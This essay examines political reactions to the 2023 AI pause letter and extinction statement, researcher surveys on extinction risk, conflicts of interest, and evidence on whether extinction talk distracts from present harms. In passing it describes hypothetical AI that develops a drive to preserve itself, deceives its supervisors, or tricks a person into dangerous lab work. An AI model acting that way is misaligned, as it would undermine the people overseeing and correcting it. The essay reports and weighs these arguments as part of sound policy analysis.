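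The British government had already promised, in its National AI Strategy of September 2021, to take seriously the long-term risk of general AI whose goals did not match people's, though few people outside the field noticed. It had also published a white paper on AI regulation on 29 March 2023, the day the pause letter came out. The plan, as Rappler recalled in its report on the Downing Street meeting, was to split responsibility for AI between existing regulators.

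The joint statement did not change that plan. The company heads agreed to work with a new Foundation Model Taskforce, which had £100 million in initial funding and would work on both AI safety and better public services. The meeting also covered voluntary safety steps the companies were considering. Much of the statement is about economic and scientific benefits. Sunak described Britain as "well placed to lead" international discussion of the safeguards.

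### The extinction statement and the replies to it

The extinction statement appeared six days later, on 30 May. Its single 22-word sentence says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the extinction statement's most prominent signatories. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed, as did Hinton, Bengio and Russell, executives from Microsoft, AI professors from Chinese universities, and researchers who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed. The organisation confirmed each name by email or personal contact, and so avoided the false signatures that had appeared on the pause letter.

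A short preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), explains that people who worried about the most severe risks found it hard to say so, and that the statement was meant to help them "open up discussion". This modest aim is much easier to achieve than a halt in training.

Sunak responded almost at once. He said that people would be concerned by reports that AI posed an existential risk like pandemics or nuclear wars, and that he wanted to reassure them that the government was "looking very carefully at this". He added that he had raised AI at the G7 summit and would raise it again on his coming visit to the United States. On 12 June António Guterres, the secretary-general of the United Nations, told reporters that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat "on a par with the risk of nuclear war". This went a little beyond the statement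 they had signed, which compared the priority that the risks deserved but not their size.

On 13 September the sentence reached the European Parliament. Ursula von der Leyen (2023), in her *2023 State of the Union Address*, read it out in full. As president of the European Commission, she leads the EU's executive. She introduced it with a warning not to underestimate "the very real threats", and then set out what Europe should do:

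- adopt the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021, as soon as possible
- help to create an international panel on AI's risks and benefits, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change
- agree minimum global standards for safe and ethical use
- open Europe's supercomputers to AI start-ups, so that they could train their models

The Commission had drafted the AI Act long before the letters, mainly to address present uses such as hiring and policing. The scientific panel responded most directly to the warning. The supercomputers would, if anything, help more companies build large models.

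### Why the shorter text travelled further

No head of government endorsed the pause, but the letter was hardly a failure. It drew a question at the White House and another in the Senate. In April, a group of members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act wrote that they agreed with the letter's core message and called for a world summit. The letter also got people used to the subject before the extinction statement appeared, though leaders repeated only the statement.

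| | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|
| Public from | 29 March 2023 | 30 May 2023 |
| Length | Several hundred words | 22 words |
| Danger | False information, lost jobs, replacement by machines, loss of control | Extinction |
| Request | Stop training models above GPT-4 for six months | Treat the risk as a global priority |
| Who would have to act | AI laboratories, then governments | Nobody in particular |
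| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | None signed | All three signed |

The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war was probably the main reason the statement influenced governments. Sunak and Guterres both repeated part of it when they spoke about AI. Ministers in 2023 had just been through Covid-19, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear threats back into the news. They could see that the signatories ranked AI risk with these dangers without understanding how an AI system might seek power. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said in the press release that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before Covid-19, and that countries had successfully cooperated on nuclear war.

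A comparison of this kind ranks the risk without giving evidence for it. The signatories offered no probability of extinction and no account of how it would happen. They did not have to think it likely. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means an average of 80 million deaths, more than most estimates for the 1918 influenza. On that reasoning, someone who is 99% sure that AI will not cause extinction can still sign. A sceptic can fairly reply that the 1% is a guess, and that the same calculation would make almost any imagined catastrophe a priority.

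It also mattered that the statement made no specific request. At the Senate hearing, the objections to the pause were that six months was arbitrary, that nobody could enforce it and that rivals abroad would carry on. These were all objections to the remedy, and a senator could raise them without saying whether the danger was real. The statement proposed no remedy to object to, but agreeing with it committed a government to very little. By 29 September, six months after the pause letter, it was clear that the leading laboratories had not agreed to stop, whereas the statement set no date by which a government could be said to have failed to treat extinction as a priority.

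The Future of Life Institute's first open letter, in 2015, was easy to sign because it asked only for research and did not mention extinction. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement also asked little of its signatories, but it explicitly warned of extinction.

The signatories also differed. The best-known businessman behind the pause was Musk, who had helped found OpenAI, had fallen out with it and was setting up a competitor, so it was easy to suspect that he wanted time to catch up. The May warning came from the people who ran the leading companies. O'Brien, reporting for the Associated Press, mentioned executives at Microsoft and Google in his first sentence. People tend to believe a manufacturer who says his own product may be dangerous, since he seems to have nothing to gain. Some suspected that the executives did have something to gain, and the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI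 warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked in its headline whether the statement was a marketing ploy. Some of them may have signed only because the statement made no firm demand. Altman, who had rejected the pause in the Senate two weeks earlier, would probably not have signed one that did.

### ChatGPT, private meetings and Britain's ambitions

The wording of the two texts may have mattered less than all this suggests. Hawley told the May hearing that it could not have taken place a year earlier, because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". Several senators had tried ChatGPT, or had their staff try it, and described the results. When Klobuchar's office asked it to write a message about a polling station in Minnesota, the message directed voters to an invented address. ChatGPT largely explains why politicians took up AI in 2023 and not in 2016. It also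 prompted some of the scientists to speak out.

ChatGPT's release can't explain why leaders treated the two texts so differently, because they came out only nine weeks apart, when ChatGPT was already famous. Using a chatbot also does not make most people think of extinction. Before the hearing, PBS NewsHour's *Watch live* listed worries about cheating at school, falsehoods, copyright and jobs.

Personal access to leaders is a better rival explanation. Altman and other company heads had been to the White House in early May, and Altman had met both Blumenthal and Booker before he testified. Marcus said that someone sitting beside Altman could see he was sincere about his fears "in a way that just doesn't communicate on the television screen". The order of events in London also supports this explanation. Sunak put his name to the words "existential threats" on 24 May, so the statement published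 on 30 May cannot have persuaded him. The three men in the room with him were about to sign that statement, and they may well have told him the same thing in person. Access explains less about von der Leyen, who cited "hundreds" of experts and read out their published words. It also didn't determine what politicians would say in public, as Blumenthal's question about jobs shows.

Britain also had its own reasons to act. Since leaving the EU it had no vote on the AI Act, and the United States had most of the leading companies. No government had yet made the most extreme risks its specialty, and Britain could plausibly do so because it had DeepMind in London and research groups at Oxford and Cambridge that had studied those risks for years. On 7 June Sunak announced that Britain would host a world summit on AI safety. Five days later he told an audience in London that he wanted the country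 to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. This ambition helps to explain why he moved faster than Biden, who had heard from some of the same company heads, though it does not mean Sunak's concern was insincere.

London's wish to take the lead cannot explain why von der Leyen quoted the statement, since the Commission did not want to help it do so. She needed Parliament and the member states to pass a law, while Sunak needed people to attend his summit. Both could cite the warning of extinction in support because the statement did not specify what anyone should do.

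## How far politicians believe AI researchers

Few politicians can judge the argument about power-seeking for themselves, so they have to decide whether to trust the people who make it. A survey is one of the few ways to find out whether more researchers agree with Hinton or with LeCun. The extinction statement gave no probability, so politicians who wanted to know how worried researchers were had to look elsewhere. The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research project in California that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016.

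### What researchers say when asked

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in one of six leading AI venues the year before. Each got one of three versions, chosen at random, of a question about human extinction. In the plainest version, they estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. The median answer was 5%. It was also 5% when the question covered only the next 100 years, but 10% when the question named people's inability to control advanced AI as the cause.

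Those answers are inconsistent, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, and one way cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. Different people answered each version, and naming a mechanism probably made the outcome easier to imagine. The figures are rough impressions, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* warns against treating them as reliable forecasts.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a newer wave, which came out in September 2026. The researchers had answered in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the details:

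| | 2023 wave | 2024 wave |
|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Answers analysed | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Extinction or similar, median | 5% | 10% |
| Extinction or similar, mean | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Even odds that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | 2042 |

The median doubled in a year, from 5 to 10, but the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small change of opinion can move the median from one round number to the next.

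The answers were also more than 18 months old when published, and researchers at the frontier companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. In a more recent but much smaller poll, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers in October 2026 whether self-improving AI could become a major risk to humanity within five years. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30% found this very plausible and 33% somewhat plausible. With so few respondents, the 30% figure has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

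The AI Impacts respondents were split on how fast AI should develop, so a legislator who believed them would still not know whether to slow it down. Asked which pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower. They agreed far more on safety research, which 72% wanted to expand. More of them worried about false information than about loss of control. Portfolio reports that 83% saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI helping to spread false information, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in anything. A researcher can think extinction fairly likely and still worry more about something else, just as a voter can worry about AI but name prices as the top problem.

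### The nine in ten who did not reply

About 90% of the researchers AI Impacts invited to the newest wave of its survey did not respond. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results would exaggerate how worried the field is. Scientific American headlined its article on the 2023 wave *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that its survey over-represented researchers worried about extinction. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", respondents were paid, and about 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it, so few people quit over the extinction questions. The best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, who are unlikely to have taken part out of fear of extinction.

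This doesn't rule out a smaller bias, and one can calculate how much a given bias would matter. In the online discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped develop the training method behind ChatGPT, considered whether worried researchers were three times as likely to respond, but thought so large a gap implausible. In the newest wave, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, a level no government would accept for a bridge. If those people were three times as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share would be 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.49), or about 26%. The median would then be below 10%, but about a quarter of the field would still put the risk at or above that level.

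### A tool or an agent

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind these numbers. He emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the study.

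The answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool. They thought that it will have no goals of its own, that we can always switch it off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. The clusters overlap, since some respondents agreed both that catastrophic risks are overstated and that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Overall, 43% agreed with the first statement and 77% with the second, and a politician could truthfully quote either figure.

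Field also asked respondents how well they knew ideas from safety research. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, while 21% knew it well or fairly well. Those who knew it were less inclined to call the risks overstated, and Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement.

The evidence for Field's explanation, that ignorance is the main obstacle to concern, is thin. The correlation was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Field also ran a small experiment that counts against his explanation. He randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts, including an essay by Russell on the danger and a news article that did not mention it. If ignorance were the main obstacle,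 Russell's readers should have become more worried. Opinions hardly moved, and the differences between texts were too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment was a weak test, though, because participants read for only five minutes and only 87 people reached that stage.

### What gets a legislator's attention

Researchers who want to persuade politicians have to compete with everything else politicians read. In a field experiment published in 2023, the American political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI policy think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislators. Some legislators received expert information about AI, some received a story, and a control group received a general message. Schiff and Schiff then tracked whether the legislators followed up, for example by clicking on links. The expert information and the stories both increased engagement,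 by about the same amount.

The experiment suggests that a researcher can get legislators' attention with expertise, and that someone with a good anecdote can get it too. One might have expected expertise to do better than anecdotes, since few legislators have any training in AI. However, clicks measure attention rather than belief, and the emails were about AI policy in general rather than extinction.

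Direct evidence on what legislators believe is scarce. Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed local officials in the United States in 2022 and 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release. The officials expected AI to increase surveillance, false information and political polarisation, and many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about it. Between the two surveys, Republican support for regulation grew to a majority. The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed foreign-policy experts, the kind of people who advise legislators, for *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, published in July 2026. Almost all agreed that governments were failing to keep pace with AI, which does not imply that they believed AI might kill everyone.

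### "The experts disagree"

A politician who wants a reason to wait can point to LeCun, who has put the risk of an AI catastrophe below 1%. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has put it at 99%. LeCun argues that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers will build in goals and guardrails as they build everything else. Hinton and Bengio reply that instrumental convergence requires no such desire. This disagreement about machines that do not exist yet divides Field's two clusters.

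Marcus supports the sceptics' case less than he seems to. He doubts the companies' forecasts of human-level AI, but his Senate testimony showed that he also worries about long-term risk and wants the companies regulated.

Hanania states the objection most directly in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*. He writes that an outsider can usually trust an expert consensus, but that this field "can't agree on anything". In the newest AI Impacts survey, a quarter of researchers put the risk at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more.

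One of his readers replied that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies, because either is far too high. This is a good answer to people who treat the spread of estimates as a reason to do nothing. It is weaker against LeCun, who rejects the premise that leads most estimates to be above zero. Another reader pointed out that some optimists may be assuming that governments will step in. If so, a legislator who cites their low estimates as a reason not to regulate is relying on estimates that assume government action.

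Waiting for the experts to agree could also take a long time. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun have argued in public since 2023 without converging.

### Who gains from the warning

Soon after the extinction statement, critics began to accuse the companies of frightening politicians into writing rules that only large companies could afford to follow. In October 2023 Ng said that some big technology companies were stoking fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of trying to capture the regulators. Two years later David Sacks, President Trump's White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

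This argument has some merit. Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency, and a licence is a smaller burden for OpenAI than for a start-up. But LeCun also had an interest, because his employer, Meta, gave its models away, and licensing would have threatened that strategy.

Politicians cannot check the argument themselves, so they have to judge the researchers, including what they stand to gain. They can look to researchers with less at stake. When AI Impacts compared groups in the 2023 survey, respondents in industry and in universities both gave medians of at least 5%. Hinton left Google before he spoke out, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 to give his warning. Some who stayed at their companies have acknowledged this conflict of interest. In 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google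 DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts, and safety staff were over-represented, so the group is not representative of the companies' workforce.

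The charge of self-interest is a better argument against particular laws than against the warning about AI. If a licensing scheme would mainly protect OpenAI, legislators have a reason to design it differently, but that doesn't change how dangerous AI is.

### Paid advisers in Washington and London

Another suspicion is that politicians believe the warning because outside funders pay the people who brief them. In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in *Politico* on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology fellows in government. Horizon fellows had worked on congressional committees that were drafting AI rules and in the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. Horizon's main funder was Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed largely by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation had also given OpenAI $30 million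 in 2017. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money. Many people in the movement regard AI as a leading threat to humanity. In September 2023 Laurie Clarke reported in *Politico*'s European edition that people with similar connections were shaping Sunak's plans.

Open Philanthropy replied that Horizon was a separate organisation. This does not fully answer the concern, because a funder does not need to give instructions to have influence if it supports a programme whose applicants already tend to share its priorities. Senators also may not know who pays the expert in their office.

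Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 and has since relied heavily on outside help with technical subjects. In December 2023 *Politico* reported that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, IBM and Nvidia were supporting another group of AI fellows in Congress, who would have remained without Open Philanthropy's money. The reporting established who had access, but what they did with it is harder to document. Open Philanthropy has also funded some of the evidence, through AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers. AI Impacts says that it has had little trouble finding money and so has little reason to please any particular donor. It also publishes its questions, so critics can at least examine the wording.

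### When the prediction counts against the speaker

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on making AI systems act in line with human values, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Such predictions make some listeners trust the speaker less, and at least one US lawmaker has said they discredit the people who make them.

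Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a scientific claim must be one that evidence could disprove, or it starts to resemble a religious argument. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, objects that making a pathogen requires the right order, temperature and environment at every step, and that one mistake can ruin it. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that a much cleverer AI system could trick a person into doing the laboratory work.

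Khlaaf is right that nobody can test a claim about extinction by waiting for it. But researchers can break the prediction into testable steps, such as whether a model helps a beginner with a dangerous experiment or deceives the people supervising it. Altman did something like this when he answered Kennedy in 2023. Someone who gives only a probability of extinction leaves a politician with nothing to check except the speaker's reputation.

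Extreme claims can also persuade. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. After his 13-minute talk, he faced about 35 minutes of questions and counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin, then questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who filled in the same survey before and after the event. Their median estimate of the risk, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%.

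That sounds like a jump of 20 points, but people chose from seven broad ranges, and the median moved up by one range. The mean rose by about six points, and 61% of the audience did not change their answer. Prior knowledge made a difference:

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
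| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

Most politicians would belong near the top of the table, but unlike this audience, they would not have chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the audience agreed with the extinction statement, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The study also had no comparison group, Soares was one of its two researchers, and some people may have raised their estimates because they had just heard him speak. An opponent on stage might have changed the result. In June 2023 LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell debated Bengio and Tegmark in Toronto, and the audience moved slightly towards the sceptics, LeCun and Mitchell.

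### From company heads to Steve Bannon

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would stay until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as they had signed the extinction statement. So did many people with no connection to AI research:

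- Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck
- Susan Rice, who was national security adviser to President Obama
- Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff
- Paolo Benanti, a friar who has advised the Vatican on AI
- Prince Harry and his wife, Meghan

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign this time, since signing would have meant agreeing to give up what they were trying to build. Their absence made it harder to call the statement a marketing ploy.

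A former admiral's signature may matter to a politician, who has to consider what supporters will think, even though it is not evidence that AI will escape control. In 2023, a Republican who repeated the warning was agreeing with Californian executives. By the end of 2025, he could say that he was agreeing with Bannon. Still, no major government adopted the ban, and Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI plan that summer, objected that the text was too vague to turn into policy. In December, more than 100 British parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, backed a call for binding rules on the most powerful systems, in a campaign run by the non-profit ControlAI.

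In September 2026 a group of 22 authors published a paper on the possibility of an intelligence explosion, the runaway self-improvement that the singularity hypothesis describes. Writing a paper commits people to more than signing a sentence, because they have to set out an argument that others can attack. Christiano, who had defended the AI Impacts survey in 2024 with a calculation about response rates, went further the same month and gave his own judgement about the near future. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that he saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". But the politicians whom Scripps News described as alarmed that month were reacting to the story of one employee who quit his job.

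## Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some of the most determined critics of the extinction statement work on harms that AI already causes, such as wrongful arrests and biased hiring. Their main objection is that talk of extinction distracts people from these harms, an objection that would apply even if every signatory were sincere.

The distraction claim is that public talk of AI existential risk leads people and institutions to do less about present harms than they otherwise would. This is hard to test because ChatGPT drew attention to almost everything about AI, which makes it difficult to know what would have happened without that talk. Suppose newspapers ran 100 articles on biased algorithms in 2022 and 300 in 2023. If they would have run 350 without the pause letter, the critics are right even though coverage tripled.

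The distraction claim also combines three separate claims about what talk of extinction does:

- It lowers public concern about present harms.
- It takes media and political attention away from them.
- It takes money and legislative time away from them.

Any of these claims can be true without the others. Voters may worry about deepfakes as much as ever while a committee spends its only AI hearing of the year on bioweapons. A survey experiment can test the claim about public concern, but the other two need evidence from news coverage, political agendas, budgets and laws.

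The worry that talk of extinction distracts from present harms predates the open letters of 2023. In an interview for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, conducted before ChatGPT's release, a humanities scholar praised the "wonderful stories" in books by Bostrom and Tegmark, but warned that a risk is not the greatest one just because it is easy to talk about. In 2025, *WHO and artificial intelligence* described this criticism as sustained.

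### What the critics wrote

In their 2021 paper "Stochastic Parrots", Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell argued that large language models stitch together likely sequences of words without understanding them. On 31 March 2023 they replied to the pause letter in a statement published by DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded. They objected that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms from AI, and they listed exploited workers, stolen data, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands.

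This was too strong, because the letter's signatories had asked whether machines should flood the news with falsehoods, and Gebru and her colleagues supported the letter's proposal to watermark synthetic media. Their point about blame was better. People who read about "powerful digital minds" may hold the machine responsible for what it does, rather than the company that chose to build and sell it. Gebru and her colleagues wanted companies to document their training data and to answer for what their products generate. If they are right about blame, talk of extinction could do damage even if coverage of present harms never fell, because readers would blame the wrong party.

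Other academics were blunter. After Hinton left Google, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, urged readers to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science". In June the journal *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its editors argued that fear of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. They thought this fear also let a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

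The philosopher Huw Price, who co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, answered the editorial in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024). He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he suggests this rate as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. By that standard, the *Nature* editors would need to be extraordinarily sure of themselves to dismiss the danger. But someone could accept Price's argument that the risk deserves attention and still think that the attention comes at the expense of people whom AI is harming now, and Price grants that time and money are finite.

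On 30 October 2023, two days before Sunak's AI summit at Bletchley Park, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners sent him an open letter, which *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) quotes at length. The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and the main trade union federations of Britain and the United States. They thought the agenda was too concerned with "remote" existential risks. For millions of people, they wrote, the harms of AI were "not distant – they are felt in the here and now". Their examples were someone fired by an algorithm and someone unfairly profiled for a loan because of their postcode.

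The signatories complained at least as much about who was invited. Technology companies had places at the summit, while most unions and campaign groups did not. The signatories argued that dealing with present harms would lay the foundations for managing future ones. A government could have met much of their complaint by inviting more of the excluded groups, while keeping extinction on the agenda.

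Some people in the industry agreed with them. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reports that Ben Brooks, head of policy at Stability AI, said at a Royal Society discussion on 25 October that the emphasis on the frontier reduced the debate to "a small basket of speculative risks". The head of Stability AI had signed the pause letter seven months earlier.

### Harris at the US embassy

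On 1 November, the first day of the summit, Vice President Harris gave a speech in London, away from the summit. According to *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she began with AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons, which she said people often call existential threats because they could endanger humanity's existence. She called them profound and said they demanded global action.

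She then turned to threats that "to many people, also feel existential". She described the older man who loses his healthcare plan, then a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition. She asked rhetorically whether each case was existential for the person or the family, and finally whether a flood of false information was existential for democracy. She concluded that AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk".

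Harris asked for action on both kinds of threat, so she was not claiming that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. She was contesting who gets to use the word "existential". If the word covers both a cancelled healthcare plan and the end of humanity, an official can no longer tell from it which of the two a proposal is meant to prevent. The broader usage also let politicians talk about both without choosing. But her spectrum left out loss of control, since both of her threats to humanity as a whole were ones that people would carry out using AI.

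### Five headlines and 10,800 readers

The best evidence on public concern comes from three online experiments that Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran in 2024 and reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans, and nobody could take part twice.

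Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants in each experiment into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in subject but not in writing quality.

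Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed up an outcome's likelihood with how bad it would be, so in the second experiment they asked separately about its impact and its likelihood over the next ten years. They used all three questions in the third.

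The extinction headlines did raise concern about extinction, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. For the distraction claim, what matters is how the same headlines affected ratings of *immediate* risks:

| Rating of immediate risks | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
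| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | <0.01 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The adjusted figure allows for the effects that will appear by luck when many hypotheses are tested. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance.

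Six of the seven estimates are positive, so if anything, people who had read about extinction became slightly more worried about immediate harms. Only one of the six is still convincing after adjustment. The one negative estimate is a drop in perceived impact in the second experiment. It is the largest effect in the table, but it is less than 5% of the scale and narrowly misses the usual threshold after adjustment. The drop did not recur in the third experiment, but half the people in the second were British and nobody in the third was, so it may still have been real in Britain.

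In every group of the third experiment, participants also thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. In this respect the public resembles the researchers in the AI Impacts survey, more of whom worried about false information than about a powerful AI with badly set goals.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that a frightening headline about extinction makes people care less about biased software. They are weaker evidence about the effect of months of such headlines. Participants read for a few minutes and rated each risk separately, so they could rate every risk highly. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes was careful to say that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

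The experiments have very little bearing on the other two claims because they tested readers, who do not decide what goes into a newspaper or a bill. An editor with room for one AI story has to choose between extinction and facial recognition, and a committee chair with one free afternoon has to choose between witnesses. Hoes and Gilardi chose what their participants read, so their results would be the same even if an editor dropped every story about bias.

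### What newspapers and politicians paid attention to

If extinction had come to dominate the news about AI, counts of articles should show it. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to sort 16,312 English-language articles on the negative effects of AI. The articles came from 27 countries and were published between January 2022 and October 2024, and each could fall into several categories.

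| What the article reported | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal risks, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights risks, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive risks, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, such as child abuse images | 8.3% |
| Existential risks | 7.2% |
| Environmental risks | 1.9% |

Discrimination alone appeared in 13% of the articles, nearly twice as many as existential risk. The existential risk figure slightly understates talk of catastrophe, because the researchers counted instructions for biological weapons as unsafe content. Even if every article on unsafe content were about such weapons, the two categories together would total less than a third of the share for societal risks. Right-leaning outlets covered existential risk in 9.1% of articles, compared with 6.8% for left-leaning outlets.

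One reason for caution is that Allaham and his colleagues could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, often because of paywalls. Another is that the language model put about 15% of 1,060 checked summaries in a plainly wrong category. More importantly, they pooled almost three years of coverage, which could hide a shift in the spring and summer of 2023, when critics say extinction pushed other stories aside. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) also finds that journalists concentrate on tangible harms, and that false information is more prominent in the news than in research papers on AI risk. So if reporters have been distracted from present harms, they have been distracted less than researchers have.

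Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examine the distraction argument premise by premise in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* and conclude that it is largely unsupported. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Some of their evidence comes from a 2023 analysis by someone who works in AI governance and is closer to the people worried about extinction than to their critics, so neither work is neutral.

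That analysis includes Google searches. Searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" were higher after the spring of 2023 than before. The analyst then tried to separate the effect of interest in extinction from that of interest in AI generally, and found no clear effect of interest in extinction on searches for most topics. It seemed to reduce searches for copyright by 0.3 standard deviations and to increase searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, by about the same amount. The method works only if no hidden factor drives both kinds of search, an assumption the analyst admits is unrealistic.

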